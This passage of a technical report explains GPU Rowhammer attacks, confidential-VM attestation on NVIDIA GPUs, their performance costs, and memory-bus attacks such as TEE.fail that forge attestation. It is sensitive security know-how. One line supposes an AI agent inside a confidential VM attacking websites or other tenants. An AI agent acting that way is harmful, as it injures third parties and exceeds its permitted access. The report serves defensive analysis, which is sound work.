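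An attacker can do more than crash the GPU, because programs can still use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after the GPU detects an error. The team prepared the page tables so that one corrupted entry would point directly to another table, and took over the host in less than a millisecond. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in places suitable for this attack. This version of the attack works only if the IOMMU is off, which the team says is common on computers running Ubuntu.

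The triple flip was more useful to the team because the GPU recorded the error as repaired. The attacker's program therefore kept running and had time to use the GPUBreach method, which works even with the IOMMU on. The team took four days to find suitable flips, but the attack then gave them full access to the GPU's memory in under two minutes.

The result against a machine with both protections comes from a single flip pattern on one card, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed elsewhere. Other usable triple flips probably exist, since the team searched only about 1% of the A6000's memory and the A5000 seems to be considerably more vulnerable. Some press reports claim more than the experiments showed. For example, The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says that the attack gave root access on all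 four cards with ECC on, but the team showed this only on the A6000.

ECC is still worth having because it corrects the vast majority of flips and turned an attack of about a minute into one that took days to prepare. But operators can no longer rely on it as a complete defence on these cards.

### NVIDIA's new advice

The Toronto team told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA published a new notice on 21 August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), an American network that shares computing capacity among researchers, NVIDIA now recommends combining several protections. It advises administrators to turn on ECC, check that the IOMMU is active, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review how they share GPUs between users. For systems that need stronger assurance, it recommends its data-centre products.

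OSG warns that a driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips. NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated route to the host. That is true of the attack that uses detected errors, but the attack that uses a triple flip succeeded with the IOMMU on.

Monitoring also has gaps. A sudden rise in corrected errors is a good warning sign, but Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops counting. The card's record of replaced rows doesn't include triple flips that ECC mistakes for single ones. An administrator who checks once a day might therefore learn of an attack only after it has succeeded.

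A lasting fix would need new hardware. Stronger error-correcting codes could repair several flips at once, but would take more memory and bandwidth than the present ones. Memory chips could also count how often each row is activated and refresh its neighbours before any cell changes. The designs exist, but how much they would slow a GPU is still unknown. In early September, TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reported that NVIDIA had no patch for GPUThor. The GPUThor team plans to release its code on 15 November 2026, which will make the attack easier to repeat.

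### Data-centre GPUs

GPUs for training large models, such as the A100 and H100, have a different type of memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which the chips are stacked. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM. The Toronto team tried GPUThor on an A30, an Ampere card with HBM2, and caused no flips. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA also saw none on cards with HBM2e, a later version.

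HBM is also vulnerable in principle. Other researchers used special laboratory equipment to flip bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, not many more than the 12,300 to 15,800 that the GDDR6 cards needed in the GPUThor tests. The A30 may have a built-in defence that the GPUThor method doesn't get around. The GPUThor team also tried the method on only one gigabyte of the card's memory.

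The same caution applies to other cards that showed no flips, including the A10, which has GDDR6 memory and belongs to the same generation as the vulnerable cards, and several models from the next generation, Ada. Not all GDDR6 cards have been shown to be vulnerable, but a failed attack is weak evidence that a card is safe. In July 2025, the A6000 seemed to produce about 16 flips per gigabyte, and a year later the same group got more than 100,000 from that type of card.

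Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can also confine a detected error to the program it affects, so other tenants' jobs may keep running. The latest memory types, HBM3 and GDDR7, have error correction inside the chips as well. But Lin and colleagues point out that the A100 still relies on the same class of ECC, so a triple flip could get past it if one occurred. Nobody has yet caused such flips on an A100, although some reports present the paper's statement as a finding that the A100 is vulnerable.

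### Which tenants are at risk

An attacker can damage another tenant's data directly only if the two have neighbouring rows in the same GPU memory. This can happen when tenants share a card through time slicing, but not when each tenant has a whole card. The Toronto researchers advise providers not to share a card between tenants who don't trust each other. They didn't test whether MIG partitions would prevent the attack, because MIG is mainly a feature of data-centre cards with HBM.

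Giving each tenant a whole GPU is not enough if the tenants run in containers on one host, because an attacker who gains root through the GPU driver can reach all of them. With GPU passthrough, the driver attacks shown so far would compromise only the kernel of the attacker's own VM. To reach other tenants, the attacker would still have to get past the IOMMU or the hypervisor.

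## Confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs

A confidential VM protects a tenant's data from the cloud provider as well as from other tenants. In 2023, NVIDIA's H100 became the first GPU that could be part of such a VM.

### The direction of protection

A TEE protects the workload from the rest of the machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker the H100's designers had in mind. This attacker controls the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, intercepts traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and may also replace the GPU's firmware or take the card out of the server. If the hardware works as designed, the attacker still can't read the patients' letters or change them unnoticed. The attacker can switch the machine off, because neither the CPU's nor the GPU's protection guarantees that the service will stay available.

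The TEE protects a confidential VM from the host, but it does nothing to stop an AI agent inside the VM from attacking a website or another tenant. The hypervisor, the IOMMU and the network rules have to block such attacks, as they do for an ordinary VM. Encryption may also make misbehaviour harder to detect, because the provider can't inspect the VM's memory.

A TEE doesn't repair faulty code either, so a malicious library in the medical company's training program could still read the letters.

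### Starting the VM and the GPU

Suppose the medical company rents a confidential VM with one H100. The company keeps its model and the patients' letters in cloud storage, encrypted with a key that it holds on its own premises. It wants to send this key only to a VM that the operator can't read.

The CPU provides the first part of the protection, through AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The processor creates a temporary key for each confidential VM, and a circuit in the memory controller encrypts what the VM writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the VM reads it back. The hypervisor still starts the VM and allocates its memory, but it never has the key, so the operator can't make use of a copy of the VM's memory. The hardware should also detect whether the hypervisor has altered or moved a page.

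A GPU is harder to include in a confidential VM than a network card, which can forward encrypted data without decrypting it. The GPU has to compute on unencrypted data, so the protected area must extend to the GPU, and the VM needs proof that the GPU is genuine and runs unaltered firmware.

According to NVIDIA's description of the H100, the host switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU's firmware wipes the memory, sets up a firewall against the host and only then opens the connection to the rest of the server. Several small processors on the GPU start in sequence, and their firmware runs only if it has a valid NVIDIA signature.

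Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire 16 MB range of control register addresses, four bytes at a time. A host normally manages a GPU through these registers, which are small storage locations for settings and status. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the locations returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't published what all of these locations do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is a risk.

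Next, the NVIDIA driver inside the VM and a processor on the GPU establish a shared secret. They use it to derive 44 keys for different purposes, such as sending commands, moving data to the GPU and moving results back. The encryption also uses a counter that increases with every message, so the GPU rejects an old message if the host records it and sends it again.

### Attestation before any data arrives

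Encryption alone doesn't verify what the company is connecting to. A dishonest operator could pass off an ordinary VM as a confidential one, or attach a program that imitates a GPU. The company therefore asks for attestation from both the CPU and the GPU.

The CPU's attestation covers the VM. As the VM starts, trusted code in the processor calculates hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the software it loads. The hardware then signs a report that contains these hashes, using a key whose certificate leads back to AMD or Intel.

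The GPU's attestation relies on a unique private key that NVIDIA burns into each H100 during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs the attestation reports. The GPU certifies this second key with the first.

A checking program in the VM sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report that must include this number, so the operator can't present an old report, along with 64 records of the GPU's firmware and settings. The program follows the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case the driver supplies a false one. It asks NVIDIA whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked, then compares the records with NVIDIA's list of correct values and rejects the GPU if any record doesn't match.

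Because this program runs inside the VM, the company can trust its result only if the CPU's report shows that the VM is running the right software. The company's key service, which runs outside the VM, checks both the result and the report against the company's policy. It sends the storage key only if both pass, so the VM holds nothing sensitive before then.

Attestation identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. A kernel with a known flaw will pass if the company's policy accepts that kernel. Attestation also depends on the signing keys staying secret, and researchers have stolen such keys from a server they had physical access to.

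### Moving data to the GPU

Once the VM has the storage key, it decrypts the model and the letters in its private memory. The CPU blocks devices from accessing this memory, so the driver encrypts the data again with the keys it shares with the GPU and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach. The host can also read this buffer, but the data in it is encrypted. The GPU copies the data, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into a protected part of its own memory. Results come back the same way.

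The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory. NVIDIA considers the data there safe from everyday physical attack tools because the memory chips are in the same package as the GPU. When the VM shuts down, the host resets the GPU, and the firmware wipes the memory before the next tenant can use it.

The host can still learn something from the traffic. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the contents of the driver's control commands but leaves most of the information around them readable. A malicious host could follow the status of these commands, and might be able to make the GPU skip or repeat some of them by changing the markers that show which command comes next. Large memory transfers took measurably longer than small ones, so a transfer's duration may reveal its size.

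Like PAGE404, these leaks reveal a tenant's activity, and none of the team's listed findings exposes the letters themselves. But the team couldn't fully examine how ordinary CUDA programs send their data, because NVIDIA doesn't publish that part of its software. They reported the problems to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining information.

Flaws in the CPU's protection are more serious because the VM holds the driver and the keys, so an attacker who breaks into it also gets access to the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies of flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX. Providers have to install firmware updates to fix these flaws.

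### Newer GPUs

The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100 and protects data in much the same way. Gu and colleagues could use only one H100 in each confidential VM on their system. GPUs in one server exchange data over NVLink, which an attacker with access to the hardware might tap. The B200, from NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink traffic, so one confidential VM can use all eight GPUs in a server.

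*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that encryption reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11% to 18%. Very small writes took about four times as long, 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

Data moving between the CPU and a B200 still has to go through a staging buffer. Confidential mode also blocks RDMA straight into GPU memory, so data for a GPU in another server has to pass through the CPUs of both machines. A new standard, TDISP, would let a confidential VM give a GPU or network card direct access to its memory, avoiding the staging buffer. The system that Asad and Grunseid tested didn't support it yet.

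### What the protection costs

Published measurements range from no noticeable slowdown to a job that takes more than 40 times as long.

The lower figures mostly come from running language models that are already loaded. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested three models on an H100 and an H200 with confidential mode on and off. On the H100, an eight-billion-parameter model slowed from 132 to 123 tokens a second, a loss of 6.9%. They conclude that most typical queries lose less than 7%, although the same model lost nearly 9% on the H200. The wait for the first token grew by up to 26%, or only about 11 milliseconds.

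Larger models seemed to lose less speed, and one with 70 billion parameters had no measurable loss on the H100. But that model produced only about 2.5 tokens a second in either mode, so a few extra milliseconds per token would have been hard to detect. Most of the researchers work at Phala Network, which has a commercial interest in confidential computing.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports less favourable results from Google's cloud. The researchers sent requests at a fixed rate to two models, each running on a single H100. In confidential mode, requests took 21% and 27% longer, and the GPU produced 15% and 17.5% fewer tokens a second. The larger model levelled off at 0.84 requests a second with 32 requests in progress, compared with 1.01 with 40 in an ordinary VM. The researchers, who work at Mozilla's Anonym,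 didn't measure what caused the delays, but they advise customers to plan for 15% to 25% more capacity.

Loading models is much slower in confidential mode. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) ran three models of 16 to 27 GB on one H100, which held only one at a time and had to keep swapping them. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31% to 41%. With a limit of 40 seconds per request, the confidential system met the deadline for 50% of requests and the ordinary one for 70%. With a limit of 80 seconds, both met it for more than 90%. The delay may therefore not matter to a company that processes documents overnight.

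A CPU can also run a language model in a TEE without a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that doing so with three sizes of Llama 2 on Intel servers reduced throughput by under 10% and increased the time per token by under 20%. In one set of tests on a single processor, TDX reduced performance by 5.5% to 10.7% compared with running directly on the machine. An ordinary VM already reduced it by 1.8% to 5.4%, so encryption accounted for only part of the loss. With two processors, TDX reduced performance by 12% to 24%, because the hardware encrypts everything that passes between them and the drivers couldn't keep data close to the processor using it. On an H100, the team measured a loss of 4% to 8%.

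The largest slowdowns come from training on several GPUs. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, report that with four GPUs, each training step took on average 8.7 times as long as it did without confidential computing. For GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, it took 41.6 times as long.

In this type of training, every GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs then combine their proposed changes to the weights by passing pieces of them around a ring. With *n* GPUs, each exchange takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, and in every step each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. If one training step needs *k* exchanges, each GPU has to perform

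4*k*(*n* − 1)

encryptions and decryptions. GPT-2 XL needed 142 exchanges, or 1,704 operations with four GPUs. ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, needed only five exchanges, or 60 operations, and took 3.3 times as long as without encryption.

Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs to run on the GPUs, because NVIDIA hadn't yet released the drivers needed for its encryption between GPUs. Running times with these programs differed by at most 16% from those on a real H100 in confidential mode, but that comparison used only one GPU, so it didn't test the links between GPUs. Each GPU also processed just one GPT-2 XL example at a time, so there was little computation relative to the amount of encryption. Combining the exchanges between GPUs into fewer, larger ones reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about three times.

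Slowdowns measured on real hardware are far smaller. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s with encrypted NVLink, and each step took 11% to 13% longer. With 8-bit numbers, which speed up the calculations more than the exchanges, one of the models took 24% longer. They trained different models from Lee and colleagues and divided the work differently, so the results aren't directly comparable. Asad and Grunseid also work at Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from low figures. Even so, a customer planning to train on B200s should expect a slowdown much closer to theirs than to a 40-fold one.

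### Why the figures differ so much

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's calculations. It mainly slows the movement of data into and out of the GPU, so the cost depends on how much of its time a job spends on that. Suppose an ordinary VM spends a share *f* of its time moving data, and that moving data takes *s* times as long in confidential mode. If the GPU can't calculate in the meantime, the whole job takes

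1 + *f*(*s* − 1)

times as long as before.

Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the swapping experiment, occupies 16.07 GB. Asad and Grunseid measured a transfer speed of 51.6 GB a second from the CPU to a B200 GPU without confidential mode. They give two speeds for confidential mode, 3.5 and about 10 GB a second, and don't explain the difference. NVIDIA reports roughly 4 GB a second for the H100 in confidential mode.

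| | Ordinary VM | Confidential VM at 10 GB/s | Confidential VM at 3.5 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the model to the GPU | 0.31 seconds | 1.61 seconds | 4.59 seconds |
| Copying it, then working for 10 seconds | 10.31 seconds | 11.61 seconds (13% longer) | 14.59 seconds (42% longer) |
| Copying it, then working for an hour | 1 hour and 0.3 seconds | 1 hour and 1.6 seconds (0.04% longer) | 1 hour and 4.6 seconds (0.12% longer) |

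In the ten-second case, the ordinary VM spends only 3% of its time copying. Copying takes 14.7 times as long at the lower confidential speed, so the total time is about 1.4 times as long (1 + 0.03 × 13.7). This estimate excludes the time to read the model from disk. Frequent swapping is therefore slow, but a chatbot that keeps its model loaded can avoid most of the slowdown.

The slowdown on Google's cloud may come from the number of separate exchanges between CPU and GPU. The amount of data doesn't explain it, since a question and its answer usually take up only a few kilobytes. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One popular program for running language models sent about 185 commands in each step of writing an answer, so the delays lengthened the step by 2.3 milliseconds, from 4.5 to 6.8.

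Software can avoid most of these delays by recording the commands once and replaying them as a single unit. In an artificial test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

Such programs also normally copy the latest token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish, and an eight-billion-parameter model lost 34% to 39% of its throughput. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker. In most of their tests on one GPU, a different model then lost about 1% or less. A much larger model lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, though the loss reached 14% when answers were short. The version of the serving software can therefore matter more than the choice of GPU.

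### Administrators inside the VM

Customers can rent this hardware from large cloud providers. Microsoft Azure offers confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs, according to Lee and colleagues. Google Cloud offers one with a single H100 and Intel TDX, the type used in the Anonym test. Amazon also offered confidential VMs in early 2025, but Lee and colleagues mention only CPU protection for them.

Kubernetes can give the operator another way into such a VM. It lets an administrator run commands inside a running container, usually to find out why a job has failed. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, point out that this also works in a confidential VM. The hypervisor still can't read the VM's memory, but the administrator gets a session with effectively root access inside the VM, where the data is unencrypted. If the cloud provider manages the Kubernetes cluster, its own employees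 may have this access and could then read the medical company's data despite the encryption.

EnclaveX, the system the paper proposes, attests the individual program as well as the VM. The CPU and GPU attestations work as before, but the key service then gives the VM only a signing key. When the training program starts, a module added to the VM's kernel hashes the program and signs the hash. The key service, which runs in its own TEE, checks the hash against the company's policy and sends the storage key to that program alone. An administrator who opens a session in the VM is running a different program, which doesn't receive the key. EnclaveX also disables the kernel's functions for dumping memory, so the administrator can't use them to copy the key from the training program.

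Schambach and colleagues tested EnclaveX on an H200 with an eight-billion-parameter model and found no measurable slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential VM. Attesting the program added 0.015 seconds to the 1.16 seconds needed to attest the CPU and GPU. In these tests, confidential mode itself increased the time between tokens by 35% to 74% compared with an ordinary VM, similar to what Asad and Grunseid found with unmodified software.

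EnclaveX is fast partly because it doesn't encrypt the program's memory separately. It relies on the VM's encryption to keep the host out and on the VM's kernel to keep the administrator out. An administrator who took over that kernel, for example through a flaw like Copy Fail, could presumably still read the key. The paper reports speed tests but no attempts to break in. The researchers used a pre-production server, so they had to skip checking Intel's signature and ignore some GPU measurements that their software didn't recognise. Some of them work at Scontain, the company behind SCONE, the software EnclaveX is based on.

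The medical company could also build its VM without the component that accepts such commands. If somebody put the component back into the start-up software that the CPU measures, the hashes would change and the key service would not send the storage key. This is simpler than EnclaveX, but the company's engineers would lose a common way to diagnose failed jobs.

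## Physical access to trusted hardware: the TEE.fail attack

The medical company sends its storage key only to a VM with a valid attestation report from the processor. Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published *TEE.fail* in October 2025. The paper showed that an attacker with physical access to one fully updated Intel server could steal the key used to produce these reports. The attacker could then use that key to make any other computer pass as a confidential VM.

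### Recognising data without decrypting it

Data travels between a server's processor and its separate memory modules over a set of wires called the memory bus. Current Intel and AMD servers encrypt a confidential VM's memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same encrypted value.

Suppose the medical company's program records at one memory address whether the letter it is reading mentions cancer. Someone with a probe on the memory bus sees only the encrypted values in the right-hand column (real ones are 16 bytes long).

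| Letter | What the program writes | What appears on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 7F2A |
| 2 | No | 7F2A |
| 3 | Yes | C491 |
| 4 | No | 7F2A |

The observer doesn't have the key but can tell that letter 3 differs from the others. If they know what letter 3 said, perhaps because they sent it themselves, they know what both values mean and can read the note for every later letter. Intel (2025) calls such a list of known values a dictionary. The observer needs a new dictionary for each address, because the address is one of the inputs to the encryption. AMD's scheme has the same property, according to *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025).

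A dictionary is useful only for data that takes few different values. Model weights are probably a poor target, since each 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which can combine in many ways, and the weights rarely change after loading. Encryption keys are random, but programs often use them to look up entries in small tables, and those lookups repeat.

### Why Intel gave up the stronger scheme

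Intel's first TEE, SGX, protected a small part of a single program, called an enclave, on ordinary PCs. Its encryption included a version number that changed with every write. *Secure Scattered Memory*, a 2024 proposal for a new kind of protected memory, gives the formula for schemes of this type as

*C* = *P* ⊕ AES(*A*, *V*),

where *P* is the data, *A* its address, *V* the version number and *C* the encrypted value. AES is a standard encryption method, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. Because *V* changes, writing "no" twice produces two unrelated values.

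Version numbers also helped to prevent replay, in which an attacker records an encrypted value and puts it back later. For example, the VM might keep a list of engineers who may read the letters, and the company might remove someone who has left. An attacker who restores the old encrypted list gives that person access again, even without being able to read it. The version numbers were also in ordinary memory, so an attacker might have restored them along with the data. SGX therefore protected them with a tree of further counters and kept the top of the tree inside the processor.

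This takes a lot of memory on a large server. In the scheme that *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) describes, every 64 bytes of data need an 8-byte version number, so a terabyte of protected data would need 128 GB for version numbers alone. According to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), each extra level of the tree multiplies the memory it can cover by eight. Chuang and colleagues say the memory to be covered rises from 512 MB on PCs to 1 TB on servers, which works out at four more levels. Fetching the version numbers also uses memory bandwidth that the customer's program needs.

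Customers wanted to run whole applications, and later whole VMs, in protected memory. Intel therefore dropped the tree on its servers and chose an encryption mode without version numbers, which adds only a small delay to each memory operation.

Intel disclosed the consequences in March 2021, when it first published the paper by its employees Johnson and colleagues. They state in a table that the server version does not protect data from alteration or replay by an attacker with access to the hardware. They add in a note that it keeps data secret only from someone who sees the encrypted values once, and not while the data is changing.

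### What the team took

Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for earlier equipment for watching a memory bus, a figure from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020). They built their own probe for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, and it works with DDR5, the memory in the newest servers. The low price matters because some projects that rely on TEEs had dismissed such attacks as possible only in well-equipped laboratories.

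The attacker must also control the host's operating system, because the probe covers only part of the memory and the data of interest has to pass through that part. This is a normal assumption for attacks on a TEE.

On the Intel server, the researchers watched the program that signs attestation data. To produce a signature, the program fills a small table with numbers and then uses pieces of a secret number to choose entries from the table. The researchers saw the encrypted entries when the program wrote them and recognised them when it read them back. The order in which the program read the entries revealed the secret number, and this gave the researchers the signing key after a single signature.

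The team obtained the server's Provisioning Certification Key. Intel certifies this key, and attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on it. The server had the status "UpToDate", meaning that Intel considered it fully trustworthy. With the key, the team could approve their own attestation keys and sign any reports they liked.

On an AMD server with a Zen 5 processor, the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running in a confidential VM. The attack worked with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding turned on, because that feature stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory but has no effect on a probe attached to the bus. The AMD result is narrower than the Intel one because these keys belonged to a program in the VM. The paper doesn't describe forging AMD's own attestation reports.

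The researchers didn't break NVIDIA's GPU either. They tested dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running containers in TDX VMs, by giving it a forged TDX report and a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer. Both reports passed, and the researchers then ran a programming notebook and a chatbot interface with no TEE protection. A GPU's report proves that a genuine GPU in confidential mode exists somewhere, but the customer relies on the CPU's report to know that the GPU belongs to their VM.

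The Hacker News reported at the time that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside the laboratory.

### Why one stolen key endangers other people

The medical company's key service can check a server only through its attestation report. The attacker has a certified key and can copy the right hashes into a forged report, so the report passes the service's checks. The service then sends the storage key to an ordinary computer, where the attacker can read it.

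So the attacker can read the patients' letters even if the company never used the server the attacker stole the key from. The attacker still has to receive the company's connection, which is easy for a dishonest firm that rents out supposedly confidential machines. If the company rents from an honest provider, the attacker would first have to divert the company's traffic.

The danger is greatest in networks that let anyone with a valid report join, as several blockchain projects do. One of them, Secret, runs contracts on private data in SGX enclaves, and all the computers that process its transactions share one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one such enclave and, without needing a forged report, used it to obtain the master key, which exposed users' data on every machine in the network.

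### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

Two attacks from the weeks before TEE.fail worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, also by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, likewise built dictionaries from bus traffic and extracted SGX attestation keys. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with the traffic using a module that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The module makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor doesn't guard. Intel and AMD had responded to BadRAM, an earlier attack of this kind, with software fixes. Servers can check for these duplicate addresses at startup, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a 2026 paper on AMD's attestation keys, notes that Battering RAM evades this check. WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that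 their attack mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mostly breaks integrity.

A newer attack, DDRop, exploits the missing replay protection directly. It silently discards some of the processor's writes, so the processor later reads old data and treats it as current. In the example of the engineers' list, the removal would never reach memory. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reported in September 2026 that DDRop works against SGX on servers, TDX and SEV-SNP, using a device that costs under $200. The attacker must already control the server's software but needs only brief access to the hardware.

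### Attacks that need only software

A malicious host can sometimes break into a confidential VM without physical access to the server. StackWarp, which researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed in January 2026, does this on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. Programs store temporary data, and the addresses to return to after a subtask, in an area of memory called the stack. The processor tracks the current position in the stack with a pointer. According to The Hacker News (2026), StackWarp lets the host move this pointer while the VM is running. The program then uses the wrong data or continues in the wrong place, and the host can run its own code inside the VM.

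The host does all this without decrypting anything. CISPA lists demonstrations against OpenSSH (which controls remote logins), sudo (which gives users administrator rights) and RSA encryption keys.

AMD assigned StackWarp the identifier CVE-2025-29943 and had already released patches for the processor's internal code when CISPA announced the flaw. AMD responded differently to TEE.fail partly because it could correct the StackWarp error in processors already in use, and partly because it accepts that SEV-SNP should resist a malicious hypervisor. A customer benefits from such a patch without having to trust the operator to install it, because the attestation report includes the firmware's security level and the key service can reject an outdated one.

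StackWarp is one of several software attacks on SEV-SNP. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows that a malicious host can change how AMD's processor routes memory traffic during start-up, so that its security processor sets up the protection incorrectly. The host can then read and change the VM's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports a 100% success rate. In November 2026, researchers disclosed two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall. AMD's first fixes for both were dated 12 August, but The Hacker News reported that AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Customers then have to wait for the server makers to release it.

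Checking the firmware version does not help if the attacker has the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract this secret from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors using only software. An insecure machine can then pass as an updated one. Attackers can therefore forge reports without physical access, although physical attacks are the ones that manufacturers have declined to block.

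### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

AMD and Intel both responded to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier position. In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel had declined to issue a CVE because it had never promised that its encryption would provide integrity or replay protection against physical attackers.

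This accurately describes the technical documents. But according to the same Intel paper that contains the table of limits, cloud providers wanted the technology so that they could tell customers "you don't have to trust us". A provider owns the building, employs the technicians and can open any server. If customers have to trust it not to open one, that claim is false.

Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rob Stubbs, a reader of his blog, defended the manufacturers, arguing that TEEs are mainly for keeping out malicious software and proving which code is running. He said that a processor can hardly protect a whole server from tampering, which requires the kind of casing that specialised key-storage devices have.

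Stubbs describes the engineering accurately, but the protection that remains is still worth paying for. Many people can attack a host over the network, including hackers who break in and administrators in other countries. Far fewer can enter the server room, and a large provider can search them, film them and log their visits. Encrypted memory protects the medical company from network attackers, apart from flaws like StackWarp. It doesn't reliably protect the company from the provider itself, a bribed technician or a government that can order the provider to cooperate. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale state surveillance as possible routes for a physical attack, and says an attacker would leave no trace.

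The manufacturers' position is much weaker for small or anonymous operators. Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs precisely so that nobody has to trust the operator, although the processors were designed for data centres where a trusted operator guards the hardware. GPU confidential computing has the same gap. Its designers assumed an attacker who might remove the card from the server, but the VM that controls the card runs on a CPU whose makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

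### Repairs and their costs

Encryption that changes with every write would remove the weakness, but it needs new processors. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't change the encryption hardware in existing processors. Sakurai judged in *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic.

Researchers have proposed designs with less overhead than the old integrity tree. *Secure Scattered Memory* reports replay protection with a 10% loss of performance compared with today's encryption. *SecDDR* (2022) would have the processor and memory modules authenticate their traffic with a shared key, so that a device between them could not alter it undetected. Memory makers would have to add new circuits and an identity key to their modules, and processor makers would have to support them.

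Software can add randomness itself, but Intel warns that doing this once only enlarges the dictionary, so the program has to change the random part at every write. If half of each 16-byte block holds a changing value, the data takes up twice as much memory. That might be acceptable for a few encryption keys, but a 16 GB model would need 32 GB.

Some Intel processors already offer an integrity mode, which stores a check code of 28 or 29 bits with every 64 bytes of data. If somebody alters the data, the code no longer matches. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM, and says it also gives better protection against Rowhammer. The mode uses no extra bandwidth because the codes occupy space meant for error correction, but this leaves less room for correcting ordinary memory faults. It also doesn't hide repeated values, and it can't stop replay, since an old value comes with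 its own valid code.

The remaining approach is to prove who holds the machine. Each processor has a unique identifier, and the manufacturer's certificate ties the attestation key to it. A report forged with a stolen key still carries the identifier of the server the key came from. If a cloud provider publishes signed statements identifying its own servers, the medical company's key service can reject any identifier those statements don't include.

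Several versions of this idea existed by September 2026. AMD has a special attestation key for registered cloud providers, called VLEK. Intel's version is Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE). *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), published in July, sets out a draft format for it. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), described in *Mind the Gap*, combines the chip maker's guarantee with one from the data-centre operator. It uses a TPM, a security component separate from the TEE that can be a chip or software. Proof of Cloud is a registry that several organisations run together. The comparison below follows Sakurai, who works at a confidential-computing company and designed TEE Anchor.

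| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Only for SEV-SNP, and apparently only for cloud providers |
| Intel POE | The machine's owner | Only for SGX and TDX |
| DCEA | The data-centre operator, with a TPM | 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM report, and any flaws in the TPM |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of organisations | Costly evidence, such as members witnessing the hardware in person, and a majority vote for each addition |
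| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that issues certificates | About 5 milliseconds per check on Intel machines, but so far only a prototype |

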